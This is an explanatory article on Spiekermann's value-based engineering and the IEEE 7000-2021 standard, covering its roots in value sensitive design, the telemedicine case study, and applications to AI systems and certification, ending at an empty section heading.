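# Value-Based Engineering and the IEEE 7000-2021 Standard

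## What are value-based engineering and IEEE 7000, and what did they take from value sensitive design?

Value-based engineering (VBE) is a method for finding out which human values a planned technical system will affect and turning them into requirements that engineers can build and test. It was developed by Sarah Spiekermann, who chairs the Institute for Information Systems and Society at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. IEEE 7000-2021 (IEEE 7000) grew out of the same work. It is a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association. As a process standard, it sets out activities for a project team to carry out and records to keep. According to the introduction in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition with the same content, organisations of any size can apply it to any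 product or service, including AI systems.

Value-based engineering and IEEE 7000 both use the term "system of interest" for the product or service being designed, together with the people, policies and organisation around it. For a shop's customer app, the system includes the sales staff who respond to it.

In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) name the value sensitive design (VSD) community as the main predecessor of their own approach, value-based engineering (VBE). Much of VBE is easiest to understand as a response to what its developers, and some philosophers, found missing in VSD.

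### Value sensitive design and its critics

Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing value sensitive design (VSD) in the 1990s, when personal computers and the web were bringing computing into ordinary homes. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics and morality. A VSD project combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the conceptual investigation, the team identifies who has a stake in the technology, which values are involved and what each value means. In the empirical investigation, the team uses interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to learn how people regard those values in practice. In the technical investigation, the team studies which features of a technology support or hinder a value. The team can take the three in any order and should go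 back and forth between them.

As an example of this work, Friedman and Hendry describe how two researchers, Mok and Hyysalo, studied whether solar panels could go on the roof of the Dipoli, a heritage building at Aalto University in Finland. They first identified the values involved, including cultural heritage, the prestige of the campus, ecological modernisation and cost. They then drew criteria, such as producing renewable energy without greenwashing, from architectural reviews and interviews with architects. Finally, they put prototype panels on the roof and assessed the building's silhouette and the expected energy output, both of which depend on the angle of the panels. They arrived at a design idea they called "subtle visibility".

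VSD also broadened the range of people designers consider. Besides direct stakeholders, who use or buy a system, it includes indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use the system but are affected by it, such as neighbours, communities and future generations. VBE adopted this distinction unchanged.

Friedman and Hendry decline to prescribe an ethical theory or a sequence of design steps for VSD, and leave each project to choose its own. For example, Aimee van Wynsberghe used care ethics to design healthcare robots within VSD, and Mary Cummings used just war theory for a military control interface.

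This openness drew the first of the two criticisms that VBE responds to. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that VSD has no method for telling "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims" of the people involved. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) build on this in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*. Interviews can show that people hold a value, but not whether they should hold it or which value should give way when two conflict. A team that answers those questions from its interview data commits the naturalistic fallacy of deriving "ought" from "is". Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn made a related criticism in 2019. According to Umbrello's summary in *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design* (2020), they argue that VSD's notion of value risks either tracking mere preferences or being an arbitrary starting point, and they would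 replace it with an account of virtues.

Friedman and Hendry answer that moral philosophy is "rife with disagreement" and likely to stay so, while technology continues to be developed. An approach that had to settle the dispute first would never design anything. They also point out that critics raise opposite objections: some philosophers find their definition of value too thin, while researchers who work with particular cultures and communities suspect it implies too much universality. They add that the duty to consider indirect stakeholders already gives moral standing to everyone a technology affects. Umbrello defends the openness as a strength and notes that VSD is committed to human well-being, justice and dignity.

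The reply explains why VSD should not impose one ethical theory on everyone, but it is less helpful to a team with conflicting interview results and no theory of its own, which is the situation Jacobs and Huldtgren worry about. They propose a "mid-level" theory, a small set of principles for one domain, like the four principles of biomedical ethics. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept respect for patients' autonomy without agreeing on why it matters.

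VBE instead introduces ethical theory when a team collects values, by asking stakeholders questions drawn from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. Jacobs and Huldtgren consider these classical theories too indeterminate to decide hard cases, but at this stage VBE uses them only to help people think of a wider range of values. The team has to justify its priorities later, when it ranks the values. Using ethical theory in elicitation therefore only partly answers Manders-Huits's criticism.

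The second criticism, from VBE's own developers, is practical. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, credit VSD with more than 200 case studies but complain that it never produced a process model that a company could follow consistently, with a traceable path from a value to a technical feature. Friedman and Hendry would probably accept that description. They hesitate to prescribe methods because the right one depends on the project, so they offer 17 to choose from. They also cite Spiekermann's early work as a legitimate way to insert parts of VSD into a standard engineering process. The two sides disagree about whether companies need a process model for VSD.

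There is some evidence on how VSD projects have gone. Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, searched the literature from 1996 to 2016 and could read 219 contributions. Nearly half applied none of the three investigations, and most of the rest analysed particular values or techniques. Only 17 developed a technology with all three. Within those 17:

- four reported going back and forth between the investigations;
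- three named a specific or reproducible method for identifying stakeholders;
- eleven described their empirical methods well enough for others to repeat them;
- seven recognised that values might conflict, and one of these had a structured, reproducible method for dealing with it.

All 17 did propose technical measures. Eleven found them by reviewing existing technology, mostly on the strength of the researchers' own background knowledge.

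The reviewers were building a rival method at the time, and they counted what papers reported, which may fall short of what teams did, since a conference paper has little room to describe revisions. But a later review by researchers not involved in VBE found similar gaps. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) examined 37 studies that applied VSD to AI. Twenty-one carried out all three investigations, and only one reported any iteration. Authors often wrote of "translating" values into design requirements but seldom explained how. I think the complaint about a missing path is largely right about the published work, whatever the merits of the proposed solution.

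### From a 2016 book to an international standard

In *Ethical IT Innovation*, Spiekermann (2016) described an early version of the method as an "ethical system development life cycle". The book has a section on VSD and contains several steps that remain in VBE, including the conceptual analysis of values and an analysis of threats and controls borrowed from security engineering.

In the same year the IEEE Computer Society set up a working group under the project name P7000, with Ali Hessami as chair and Spiekermann as vice-chair. Spiekermann also wrote the draft the group started from. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the group had more than 30 experts from software and systems engineering and from philosophy, and collected over 1,000 suggestions, criticisms and change requests in four rounds of comments between 2017 and 2020. The IEEE's standards board approved the result on 16 June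 2021, and the IEEE published it on 15 September. In November 2022 it also became an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, through a fast-track procedure for adopting a partner organisation's text. Spiekermann (2023) turned the method into a handbook, *Value-Based Engineering*, which its publisher advertises as the only available guide to compliance with IEEE 7000.

VBE and IEEE 7000 are closely related, and Spiekermann was central to both, but they are not identical. The standard is a consensus text, whereas Spiekermann's articles carry a notice that they represent her views and not necessarily those of the IEEE. Some terms differ, such as the standard's "value demonstrator", which VBE calls a "value quality". Spiekermann (2021) writes in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that the standard matches VBE's route from principles to practice "in large parts".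 VBE adds, for instance, a more demanding design route for high-risk systems, built around a kind of impact assessment that other standards already describe.

### Three layers of value

VBE sorts values into three layers. Spiekermann's favourite example is a fashion shop that plans to track customers' locations indoors to help older people shop.

A core value is central to the system in its context, and people usually seek it for its own sake. For a shop's app, it might be helpfulness. A value quality is a concrete way in which the core value shows itself or is undermined. For helpfulness, the qualities include quick access to a sales assistant, easier orientation in the shop and time saved. A value disposition is a feature of the system that enables or inhibits a value, such as a big green button in the app that calls staff to where the customer is standing.

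Engineers control only the third layer directly. They can build the button, but the customer experiences helpfulness only if she finds the button and somebody comes. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore treat hiring enough staff as a system requirement, on a par with technical features. The layers also help a team see that one feature can serve one value and harm another. For example, the location data behind the button could undermine privacy.

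The scheme comes from Max Scheler, a German philosopher of the early twentieth century. Scheler called his ethics "material", or non-formal, because it starts from the content of values, whereas Kant tried to derive duty from the form of a moral rule. Things, people, activities and relationships can all bear value. The values themselves do not depend on anyone's liking them. Spiekermann and Winkler compare them to the principles of geometry and to Plato's ideas, and argue that privacy keeps its value even if a chief executive thinks it outdated. People become aware of values by feeling them, as an attraction or, with negative values, a repulsion.

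Friedman and her colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that values depend substantially on the interests and desires of people within a culture.

Many philosophers would reject Scheler's position. J. L. Mackie gave the best-known arguments against objective values in 1977. He argued that moral codes differ so much between societies that it is simpler to explain them by ways of life than by better or worse perception of the same values. He also argued that values that exist independently of everyone, yet move whoever perceives them, would be unlike anything else we know of, as would the faculty for perceiving them. Scheler's appeal to feeling raises another problem. He allowed that people can be blind to values or deceived about them, so when two stakeholders feel differently, a team needs some way other than a further feeling to tell which of them is mistaken. In Scheler's favour, moral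 experience often feels like discovery. People who come to see that a practice is cruel rarely describe this as a change of taste.

Scheler's theory gives VBE a principled distinction between values and preferences, which Manders-Huits found missing in VSD. The distinction is hard to apply in a workshop, because a stakeholder who perceives a value and one who merely wants something may use the same words.

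Little of the VBE process depends on Scheler's metaphysics. A team could collect values, sort them into the three layers, rank them and derive requirements while believing that values are only deeply held human attitudes. The method also doesn't rely on feeling alone. Stakeholders asked about privacy and voice assistants might object to the sale of their recordings, to unauthorised recording or to poor security. European data protection law covers far more points than these, so the team completes the list of value qualities from law and philosophy, a step that VBE takes from VSD's conceptual investigations. The larger claim that the outcome is ethical, and more than a careful record of what a group of people cared about, does depend on Scheler. Scheler also influenced VBE's conviction that a team should get to know the people and the place before it consults any list of principles.

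### Why the method starts without a list

Companies and public bodies have published many lists of ethical principles for technology. Spiekermann cites a review of 84 of them by Anna Jobin and colleagues, which found that the most common principles were transparency, fairness, non-maleficence, accountability and privacy. She would like engineers to observe all five as basic hygiene, but she objects to starting from them.

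One reason is that the usual lists are short and rather technical, and include neither compassion nor toughness. In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa in the United States replied that it wished it had arms to give a cuddle, which expresses compassion. The assistant of the Russian company Yandex replied that nobody had said life was fun, which expresses toughness. A child who grows up with either kind of answer might learn something from it.

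Spiekermann's other reason is that a list primes the people who read it. Innovation management students in Vienna analysed the fashion shop's tracking system in two groups. One group had received a list of values that included privacy, and it named customers' privacy as the most important ethical challenge. The other group, which had no list, went to the shop, talked to elderly customers and concluded that help was the most essential value the system could offer. They also learned that these customers considered privacy secondary once they got real help in exchange for their location data.

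This classroom comparison is weak evidence because it was not a controlled experiment. The groups differed in both the list and the visit, so the visit alone might account for the result. Spiekermann doesn't report the number of students or how they came to be in each group. The two findings are also compatible, since one concerns the chief ethical challenge and the other the chief benefit, and a tracking system can have both. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that students who talk to customers learn things that no general list contains.

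Some VSD researchers defend lists of values. Friedman and Peter Kahn published a list of 12 in 2003, when human values got little attention in design, partly to justify devoting project resources to such values. Friedman and Hendry concede that any list will be incomplete and may privilege the groups who see their own values in it. Without a list, however, every project has to spend time identifying and defining values from scratch. IEEE 7000 also lists typical ethical values, in an informative and therefore non-binding annex.

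VBE also relies partly on lists. When a company ranks its values, it has to check the ranking against laws, human rights agreements and existing ethical guidelines. Spiekermann wrote in 2021 that this check would put privacy ahead of help in the shop. A year later, she and Winkler wrote more cautiously that privacy might come first, or at least rank high enough for the system to comply with the law. Either way, the check protects customers who would gladly share their location to get a quick answer from a sales assistant, and who may have little idea what else a retailer can do with the data.

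## How does the process turn stakeholder values into system requirements?

IEEE 7000 divides the work into five processes. The ISO/IEC/IEEE edition has a separate clause for each process, covering its purpose, activities, inputs and outputs. The table uses the standard's names for the processes and describes their inputs and outputs in Spiekermann and Winkler's simpler terms for VBE.

| Process | What the team starts with | What it produces |
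|---|---|---|
| Concept of Operations and Context Exploration | An idea for a system, or an existing system | A description of the system, its data flows, partners and likely settings, and a list of stakeholders |
| Ethical Values Elicitation and Prioritization | That description and a group of stakeholder representatives | Core values with their value qualities, in order of priority, and a signed statement of the system's value mission |
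| Ethical Requirements Definition | The ranked values, plus law and literature on each | Ethical value requirements (EVRs), which are organisational or technical requirements that serve a value quality |
| Ethical Risk-Based Design | The EVRs | Threats to each EVR, and system requirements that counter them |
| Transparency Management (throughout) | Results and decisions from the other processes | A Value Register, and a public version of the value mission |

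VBE's developers tried the early processes on a Viennese telemedicine start-up they call TM. *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann-Hoff, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) follows a draft of the standard in which eliciting values and ranking them were still separate processes. It ends by recommending a risk assessment. Spiekermann and Winkler sketch how TM could have continued through the later steps.

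### Describing the system

TM planned to let patients talk by video to its own doctors, who would give a first diagnosis, write prescriptions and sick notes, and refer patients to specialists. Its selling point was a database of good specialists, which TM would fill by asking doctors around the country to name only colleagues they would go to themselves. In the long run, the company also wanted to use patients' data to train an AI diagnosis tool.

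A team writes such a plan down as a concept of operations, an outline of the system's parts, users and data flows, and then imagines the system in wide use. The analysts assumed that TM's referrals would bring in 30 to 40% of the recommended specialists' business. This assumption proved important because a service that supplies a third of a specialist's patients can change how doctors treat one another, which a small referral service can hardly do.

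The team also checks how much control the company has over its partners, because patients will blame TM if their records leak from a rented server. TM had the resources to audit its planned cloud provider. It had little influence over video-chat providers, which offered only standard contracts, so it was looking for software it could buy and run itself, which is demanding for a company with a budget for five people.

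Finally, the team lists the stakeholders. TM had 20, including students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam, elderly people without internet access and uninsured patients who spoke no German. The indirect stakeholders included young doctors whose reputation was not yet good enough for them to be recommended.

### Collecting and grouping the values

Stakeholder representatives then answer three questions, each drawn from an ethical theory. In the version that Spiekermann and Winkler gave in 2022, they are roughly as follows:

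- Utilitarianism: which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would such use do to the character of the affected people in the long term?
- Duty ethics: which personal maxims or value priorities does the system affect that the project team considers important enough to preserve in society?

All three theories come from the Western canon, so a team can add a fourth question based on the philosophical or spiritual tradition of the place where people will use the system. In 2020, Spiekermann and Winkler required this question in VBE, but in 2022 they wrote only that IEEE 7000 encourages it. For TM, the analysts used the three Western questions.

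TM's business plan had listed 12 values, including efficiency, convenience, flexibility, security and privacy. The answers to the three questions contained 214 mentions of negative effects on values and 253 of positive ones. Many were concerns that a founder would be unlikely to put in a business plan. For example, doctors who rate each other might become competitive, greedy or dishonest. People who can reach a doctor at any moment might become less patient, and easy access to sick notes might tempt them to lie.

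Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues report that these answers came from a master's class in innovation management, whose students imagined the stakeholders' points of view after TM's chief executive had presented the business to them. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) count 35 students in 18 teams, almost certainly in the same class. The 2020 article on VBE calls the participants "stakeholder representatives", which could mislead a reader. Students can speak from experience about sick notes and exams, but they had to guess what a country doctor or a chronically ill patient would care about.

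A fair comparison for the 12 values in the business plan is roughly 100 values, not the 467 obtained by adding the published figures of 214 and 253. Those figures include every mention, so ten teams worrying about privacy add ten to the total. After removing duplicates, Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues had 93 distinct values. The 2022 article instead gives 54 distinct values that TM might harm and 63 that it might promote, based on a separate analysis by Bednar and Spiekermann, who used a category system first developed for other products. These add up to more than 93, probably because a value such as privacy can appear on both sides. Any such total also depends on how finely the coders sort, and the list of 93 has separate entries for "self-caring" and "self-care". The gap is still large, although the plan's writers had not set out to list every value.

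The Value Lead, whom earlier papers call the "value expert", sorts the answers into core values and value qualities. One participant worried that patients might lie over video to get a quick sick note, and asked whether the service encouraged a lack of accountability. The participant named accountability, but the analysts had to infer that the worry also concerned honesty. For TM, this work took several days and produced 14 core values: trust, equality, efficiency, privacy, honesty, accuracy, knowledge, comfort, reliability, help, fairness, patience, safety and empathy. Health is not on the list because the analysts thought all the other values served it.

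The analysts chose these mainly by how often they came up. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that frequent values can overshadow more essential ones, so the Value Lead should use judgement as well as counting, then check the result with the stakeholders.

### Putting the values in order

To rank TM's values, the analysts spread pictures of the 14 clusters on a table, and the chief executive moved them around until they formed a coherent story about the business. Three strategies emerged:

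- With knowledge first, TM would become a platform where doctors help each other with difficult cases.
- With comfort first, it would be the place patients turn to whenever they feel unwell, at a higher cost and with some risk of making them dependent.
- With equality first, it would be a lean help desk that gets anyone to a good specialist, whatever their money or insurance.

The analysts recommended ranking knowledge first. TM needed the lasting support of the medical profession, and they expected that doctors who helped each other on the platform would naturally come to recommend each other. The chief executive chose equality instead, saying that making money was not his highest priority. Empathy, fairness and efficiency ranked lowest. Fairness's low rank is odd in a plan led by equality, especially as the fairness cluster included a warning that insincere recommendations might shut out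 good doctors.

The analysts then checked the ranking of values against the law. No international agreement conflicted with it, but they moved privacy ahead of trust because of European data protection law. They also drafted a policy statement for the chief executive to sign, which promised a platform "maximally inclusive for any patient".

The order changes what engineers build. A platform for sharing knowledge needs a secure store of patient data that many doctors can consult, whereas the help desk would keep as little data as possible. The standard gives airport body scanners as an example. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into the Design Process*, manufacturers used to put speed and efficiency ahead of privacy, and passengers often found the scans invasive.

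### From values to testable requirements

The team first draws on law and philosophy to add value qualities that stakeholders did not mention, a step called conceptual analysis. For example, TM's participants had associated privacy with control over health data, data security and the chance to remain anonymous. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds others, such as the right to take one's data elsewhere, the quality of the data and legitimate grounds for any further use.

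At this stage, the analysts also dropped value qualities that TM could not influence by any organisational or technical measure. This keeps the list workable, but a harm that a company cannot prevent may be the best reason not to build the system, so the company needs to consider such harms before dropping them.

The team then writes at least one EVR for each remaining value quality. Under equality, TM's value qualities included patient inclusion and access to specialists. Spiekermann and Winkler show five EVRs derived from them, none of which is technical. TM would have to find specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price, since a recommendation is useless to someone who cannot pay for the appointment. Another value quality, equal care during the video call, could lead to a technical feature, an interface that hides patients' insurance status from TM's doctors.

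An EVR is useful to engineers only if they can tell when they have met it. In the case study's value clusters, the requirements are still labels such as "+ specialist quality" and "- patient sincerity", which nobody could test. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend setting a minimum threshold for each EVR, citing European companies that claim to obtain informed consent with long legal texts that laypeople can hardly understand.

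The Value Register records the whole chain under a numbering system. The table follows one privacy requirement through that chain. The core value, the value quality and the substance of the EVR come from Spiekermann and Winkler. The numbers, threshold, threat and control are illustrative.

| Entry in the Value Register | Content |
|---|---|
| Core value 2 | Privacy |
| Value quality 2.1 | Informed consent |
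| EVR 2.1.1 | Patients can give consent easily, with information that they can find at once and understand as laypeople |
| Threshold (illustrative) | At least 9 out of 10 test patients can say correctly who will receive their health data |
| Threat (illustrative) | Patients in a hurry to see a doctor accept a long text without reading it |
| Control (illustrative) | Before the call, a short notice in plain language appears, with equally prominent buttons to accept and decline |

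A threat is something that could stop the system from meeting the ethical value requirement (EVR), and a control is the system requirement that counters the threat. If only six out of ten test patients give the right answer, the notice has failed, even if the software works as specified.

Two competent teams could produce different registers for the same system. Spiekermann and Winkler themselves treat security as a core value in one passage, with confidentiality as one of its value qualities, but in another they treat security as a value quality of privacy and confidentiality as an EVR. An auditor can use the register to trace how a team reached a decision, but needs other grounds for judging whether the decision was right.

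### Three routes into the design

VBE offers three routes for putting an EVR into practice. Some EVRs need only organisational action, such as recruiting affordable specialists.

Most technical EVRs go through a light risk analysis. The team asks which threats are realistic, chooses a control for each and builds the controls into a prototype together with the ordinary functional requirements. Designers often invent typical users to design for, and Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that they do the same for indirect stakeholders. TM's designers could imagine a doctor who recommends colleagues. She might want to stay anonymous, while TM might have to say who its judges are for people to trust the database.

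A full impact assessment is necessary when the law or a human rights agreement protects the value, or when a failure could plausibly harm someone's life or health. The team asks what would happen to each group of stakeholders if the system did not meet the ethical value requirement (EVR). It examines how likely each threat is or, for social values that are hard to quantify, whether the threat is realistic. It then picks controls of matching strength and records the remaining risk. The team may have to build the system from scratch, because existing components may not have gone through this analysis.

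Privacy at TM belongs on this last route, and the consent requirement in the table would too. The GDPR classes health data as sensitive and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues therefore advised TM to carry out the draft standard's risk assessment or a recognised privacy impact assessment.

Whichever route an EVR takes, the team monitors after launch whether the controls are effective and looks for effects that nobody predicted. It feeds these effects back into the ranking or uses them to define new EVRs.

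### Who decides the order?

A year into the project, the analysts told TM's chief executive that rivalry and distrust among doctors could undermine his idea, which he did not want to hear. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which finally declined to cooperate, and he gave up on ranking doctors.

The outcome fits the warning, but it is limited evidence for the method. Spiekermann and Winkler do not report why the associations refused, nobody tried the knowledge strategy, and the story comes from the people whose advice he rejected. An early conversation with one of the associations might have been enough to suggest that doctors would dislike a ranking, without applying three ethical theories. VBE requires teams to involve real representatives of indirect stakeholders from the start, but in this case students took their place.

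Value-Based Engineering ranks a company's values, whereas designers using Value Sensitive Design usually treat a conflict between values as a tension to balance and try to keep all the values intact. Spiekermann and Winkler base the ranking on Scheler, who held that values have a natural hierarchy in which higher values last longer, satisfy people more deeply and are more clearly worth having for their own sake. Respect between doctors therefore ranks above the efficiency of a database, because one can sensibly ask what efficiency is good for, but hardly anyone would ask this about respect.

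An agreed ranking of values helps engineers with a limited budget decide what to do first and spares them from arguing over each conflict during development. But a team that ranks respect above efficiency still has to decide how much efficiency to give up for a little more respect, when giving it up may mean a longer wait for someone in pain.

Scheler's hierarchy also had little influence on the ranking at TM. The analysts preferred knowledge to equality for strategic reasons and moved privacy up for legal reasons. Even after the ranking, according to Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues, TM still had to "balance" access to health data and patients' privacy with the need for accurate advice. VBE seems only to postpone the balancing that VSD does openly.

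Nor does the hierarchy appear among the standard's seven ranking criteria, as Spiekermann and Winkler quote them in 2022:

- stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm;
- the organisation does not use people merely as a means;
- its leaders can accept responsibility for the order according to their personal maxims;
- it respects its own stated ethical principles, if it has any;
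- it can commit to the order in its business mission;
- it preserves the environment as far as possible;
- it considers existing ethical guidelines.

Three of the seven criteria refer to the convictions or plans of the organisation and its leaders. A critic could object that management can steer the result, and that an executive with convenient maxims will easily meet these criteria.

VBE has several safeguards against this, and law is the firmest because the company does not write it. Spiekermann and Winkler treat regulation and human rights agreements as limits that no ranking may violate. However, the law covers only some values. At TM, it could justify ranking privacy above trust, but it provided much less guidance on envy between doctors.

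Stakeholders' consent could cover the rest. Spiekermann and Winkler write that executives should not settle the ranking by "brute force" or without the representatives' true consent. However, their article presents this as a recommendation, not a VBE requirement, and representatives chosen by the company may be easy to persuade. The case study describes TM's ranking as a discussion between the chief executive and the analysts, with no vote or veto for anyone else.

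Having to sign a ranking may make an executive think more carefully about it, though it cannot stop a bad one. The signature also lets investigators see later who decided. At Volkswagen, it took months to establish who had ordered the software that falsified the cars' emissions.

VBE also requires companies to consider not building the system. This is the most radical safeguard and the hardest to use, because the people who decide have usually put money and years into the idea. All three strategies for TM involved going ahead.

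These safeguards keep management within the law and make its choices visible, but they still leave it considerable influence over the outcome. Managers don't always use that influence with bad intent. TM's chief executive sincerely wanted poor patients to see good doctors, and the analysts also had considerable influence, since they named the values, grouped them into clusters and recommended which to put first. He resisted the warning largely because it came after he had decided what the business was for. Spiekermann and Winkler concluded from the case that companies should introduce VBE in the earliest possible phase of product design.

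## How has the method been used for AI systems?

IEEE 7000 applies to AI systems in the same way as it does to a telemedicine platform or a body scanner. Only one of its annexes, "Control over AI systems", has AI in its title. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) edition, this annex is about two pages long and is not binding.

The standard also explicitly offers no specific guidance on designing algorithms that apply values such as fairness or privacy, according to *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies.

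IEEE 7000 can help a team choose a definition of fairness for an AI system, but the team has to look elsewhere for guidance on the statistics and on training the model. Suppose a program selects young people for a course that 50 of 100 city applicants and 20 of 100 rural applicants would complete. A program that predicts this perfectly accepts those 50 and 20, so city applicants have two and a half times the chance of a place. To give both groups the same chance, it would have to reject city applicants who would finish or accept rural applicants who would not. Equal accuracy and equal chances are both reasonable definitions of fairness. With IEEE 7000, the team can ask rural applicants for their views, choose a definition and record it as an ethical value requirement (EVR) with a threshold.

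### Yoma, a business assistant and the German army

The developers of value-based engineering (VBE) tried the method with UNICEF on Yoma, a platform for young people in Africa. *Digitale Ethik ist ein Weg, wie wir Technologie für die guten Zwecke* (Jordanova-Duda, 2022), a newspaper profile of Spiekermann, reports that the work turned Yoma from an AI-driven system for capturing talent into a community platform for mutual support. If so, the main effect of VBE on the project was that AI was no longer central to it.

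Spiekermann's abstract for a talk on the method almost certainly describes the same project. The team described the system, its stakeholders and its data sources, then collected values, ranked them and translated them into EVRs. The talk did not cover the design phase. None of these accounts explains which value or stakeholder prompted the change, or what engineers then built differently.

The change resembles the advice VBE's developers gave the telemedicine start-up TM, favoring a platform on which doctors help each other over one that ranks them. Perhaps stakeholders in very different places dislike systems that rate people. But the same researchers took part in both projects, and their preferences may have influenced the results.

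Spiekermann and Winkler quote Yoma's chief technology officer, Lohan Spies, as estimating an "80–85% change" in the way one designs a system. He said he would "definitely use it again", especially because the method served stakeholders and not the usual "founder-mentality". The percentage is one person's impression, given to Spiekermann herself in a debriefing interview, and has no baseline. It refers to the way of working, not to the share of Yoma's features that changed. His wish to use the method again is more informative, because he knew how much work it had been.

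The second case comes from Svenja Schröder, head of requirements engineering at the Austrian IT consultancy msg Plaut. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, she describes a project for Austria's largest private education provider, which offers coaching, training and apprenticeships. The two companies are developing a new system for running the provider's business, with an AI-powered assistant. They held a series of workshops based on IEEE 7000 to find risks early and involved the works council, which represents employees.

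Schröder credits the workshops with exposing blind spots and building trust, and reports that the client valued them for letting people discuss their worries and wishes openly. She doesn't name any risk the workshops found or any feature that changed because of them. Her account therefore supports only the claim that IEEE 7000 gave employees and management an occasion to talk about an AI system before it arrived. A works council can raise objections without a standard, but it may not hear about a new system until the important decisions have been made.

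Yvonne Hofstetter and Joseph Verbovszky applied VBE to defence in *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*, a study for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg. Innere Führung, the leadership philosophy of the German armed forces, treats soldiers as citizens in uniform, who keep their conscience and must refuse criminal orders. In a 2025 white paper on trustworthy military AI, the European Defence Agency recommended VBE for the design of all systems.

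VBE is difficult to apply to military AI for at least two reasons. First, engineers control only a system's features, and no feature amounts to a conscience, though they could give a commander enough time and information to use his own. Second, VBE requires representatives of indirect stakeholders, who for a weapon include civilians in a future war zone and arguably enemy soldiers. A humanitarian organisation could speak for the civilians, but the armed forces might not want to show it the plans.

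### Language models that draft requirements

In *The Ethical Requirements Stack*, Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could help write ethical requirements. They present their scheme as aligned with IEEE 7000, but they used ECCOLA, a set of cards with questions on themes of AI ethics, instead of the standard's process.

Ten researchers in software engineering, information systems and cybersecurity took part in two workshops of about three hours each. They played managers, developers and other stakeholders of an imaginary fitness-tracking app. They used seven of the cards to identify concerns and wrote each one as a short "user story", such as a user's wish to keep her fitness data private. They then turned the stories into requirements and refined the wording. The privacy story, for example, led to the requirement that users can delete their data at any time.

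ChatGPT received the description of the app, the cards and any stories from the participants. Its first answers were vague and mixed requirements with user stories. They became usable after the researchers told it to keep to the card's theme and write requirements that someone could act on.

The exercise produced 869 requirements, 620 from ChatGPT and 249 from the participants. ChatGPT covered every theme, and its requirements were mostly detailed enough for a developer to take on as tasks. The participants concentrated on broader goals, particularly communication with users. Both did poorly on stakeholder analysis. The participants wrote no requirements for it, and ChatGPT sometimes treated the card as an ethical principle instead of a prompt to identify whom the app affects.

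ChatGPT's larger number of requirements is little evidence of quality, since a language model will write as many as someone asks for. People also had to remove irrelevant and invented requirements, which used up some of the time saved. Agbese and colleagues call the workshops an exploratory demonstration, with one scenario, one version of ChatGPT and no deployment.

For VBE, the failure on stakeholder analysis is the most important result, because the rest of the method builds on that step. The privacy example also shows how much translation can leave out, since a right to delete data does not stop the company from selling it first. A Value Register would list deletion as one of several value qualities of privacy, and a language model might well be good at suggesting the others during the conceptual analysis. It would be a poor substitute for the stakeholders, for the same reason that students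 were a poor substitute for them at TM.

Agbese and colleagues also criticise IEEE 7000 itself, because they think its phased, linear process can fit badly with agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles and revise their plans after each. Spiekermann disagrees. She told Jordanova-Duda that the standard suits iterative software development because it provides for monitoring and adjustment, and she compared accidentally undermining a value to a software bug. The standard allows any development method, but a team that releases a new version every two weeks cannot convene its stakeholders and rank its values each time, so it would need a rule for when a change is big enough to reopen the analysis.

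### Certificates and public bodies

Since 2024, Austria's national standards body, Austrian Standards, has offered a certificate in the method called "Value-based Engineering Ambassador for Ethical IS & AI". According to CEN-CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award for Digital Humanism*, the certificate combines the ISO edition of IEEE 7000 with elements of ISO/IEC 42001. The two standards complement each other, since ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation's policies, responsibilities and regular reviews for all its AI, while IEEE 7000 deals with the values in one particular system.

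The programme document from Austrian Standards (2024) limits the certificate to the competence of individuals. The certificate shows that someone knows the method but does not assess the products they work on. WU Vienna, Spiekermann's university, reports in *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* that 43 professionals were certified in the first nine months and that more than 250 students have been trained since 2021. The university also writes that BMW has successfully tested the standard, but gives no details of the test.

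A separate IEEE scheme, CertifAIEd, assesses AI products. According to a press release on PresseBox, its criteria derive from IEEE 7000, and TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, completed its first CertifAIEd assessment in summer 2024 after about a year. The criteria include accountability, privacy, algorithmic bias and transparency, which is close to the kind of list Spiekermann doesn't want designers to start from. A fixed list makes more sense for an assessor, who has to treat different products alike, but a product can pass on all four without anyone having asked the people it affects what they value.

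The City of Vienna has included VBE in its digital agenda for 2030. It plans to use the method to improve mein.wien, its online portal for citizens, and wants at least one certification against the standard. The city held a workshop on VBE in October 2024. The plan and the workshop do not show that the portal has changed, and a portal for city services would test VBE in public administration more than in AI.

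In 2022 Spiekermann told Jordanova-Duda that it was enormously important for the EU and the OECD, which both write principles for AI, to implement the standard as well. The OECD added IEEE 7000 to its catalogue in July 2026. The catalogue covers initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. The entry makes the standard easier for policymakers to find but does not commit any government to using it.

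### Following the standard and obeying the law

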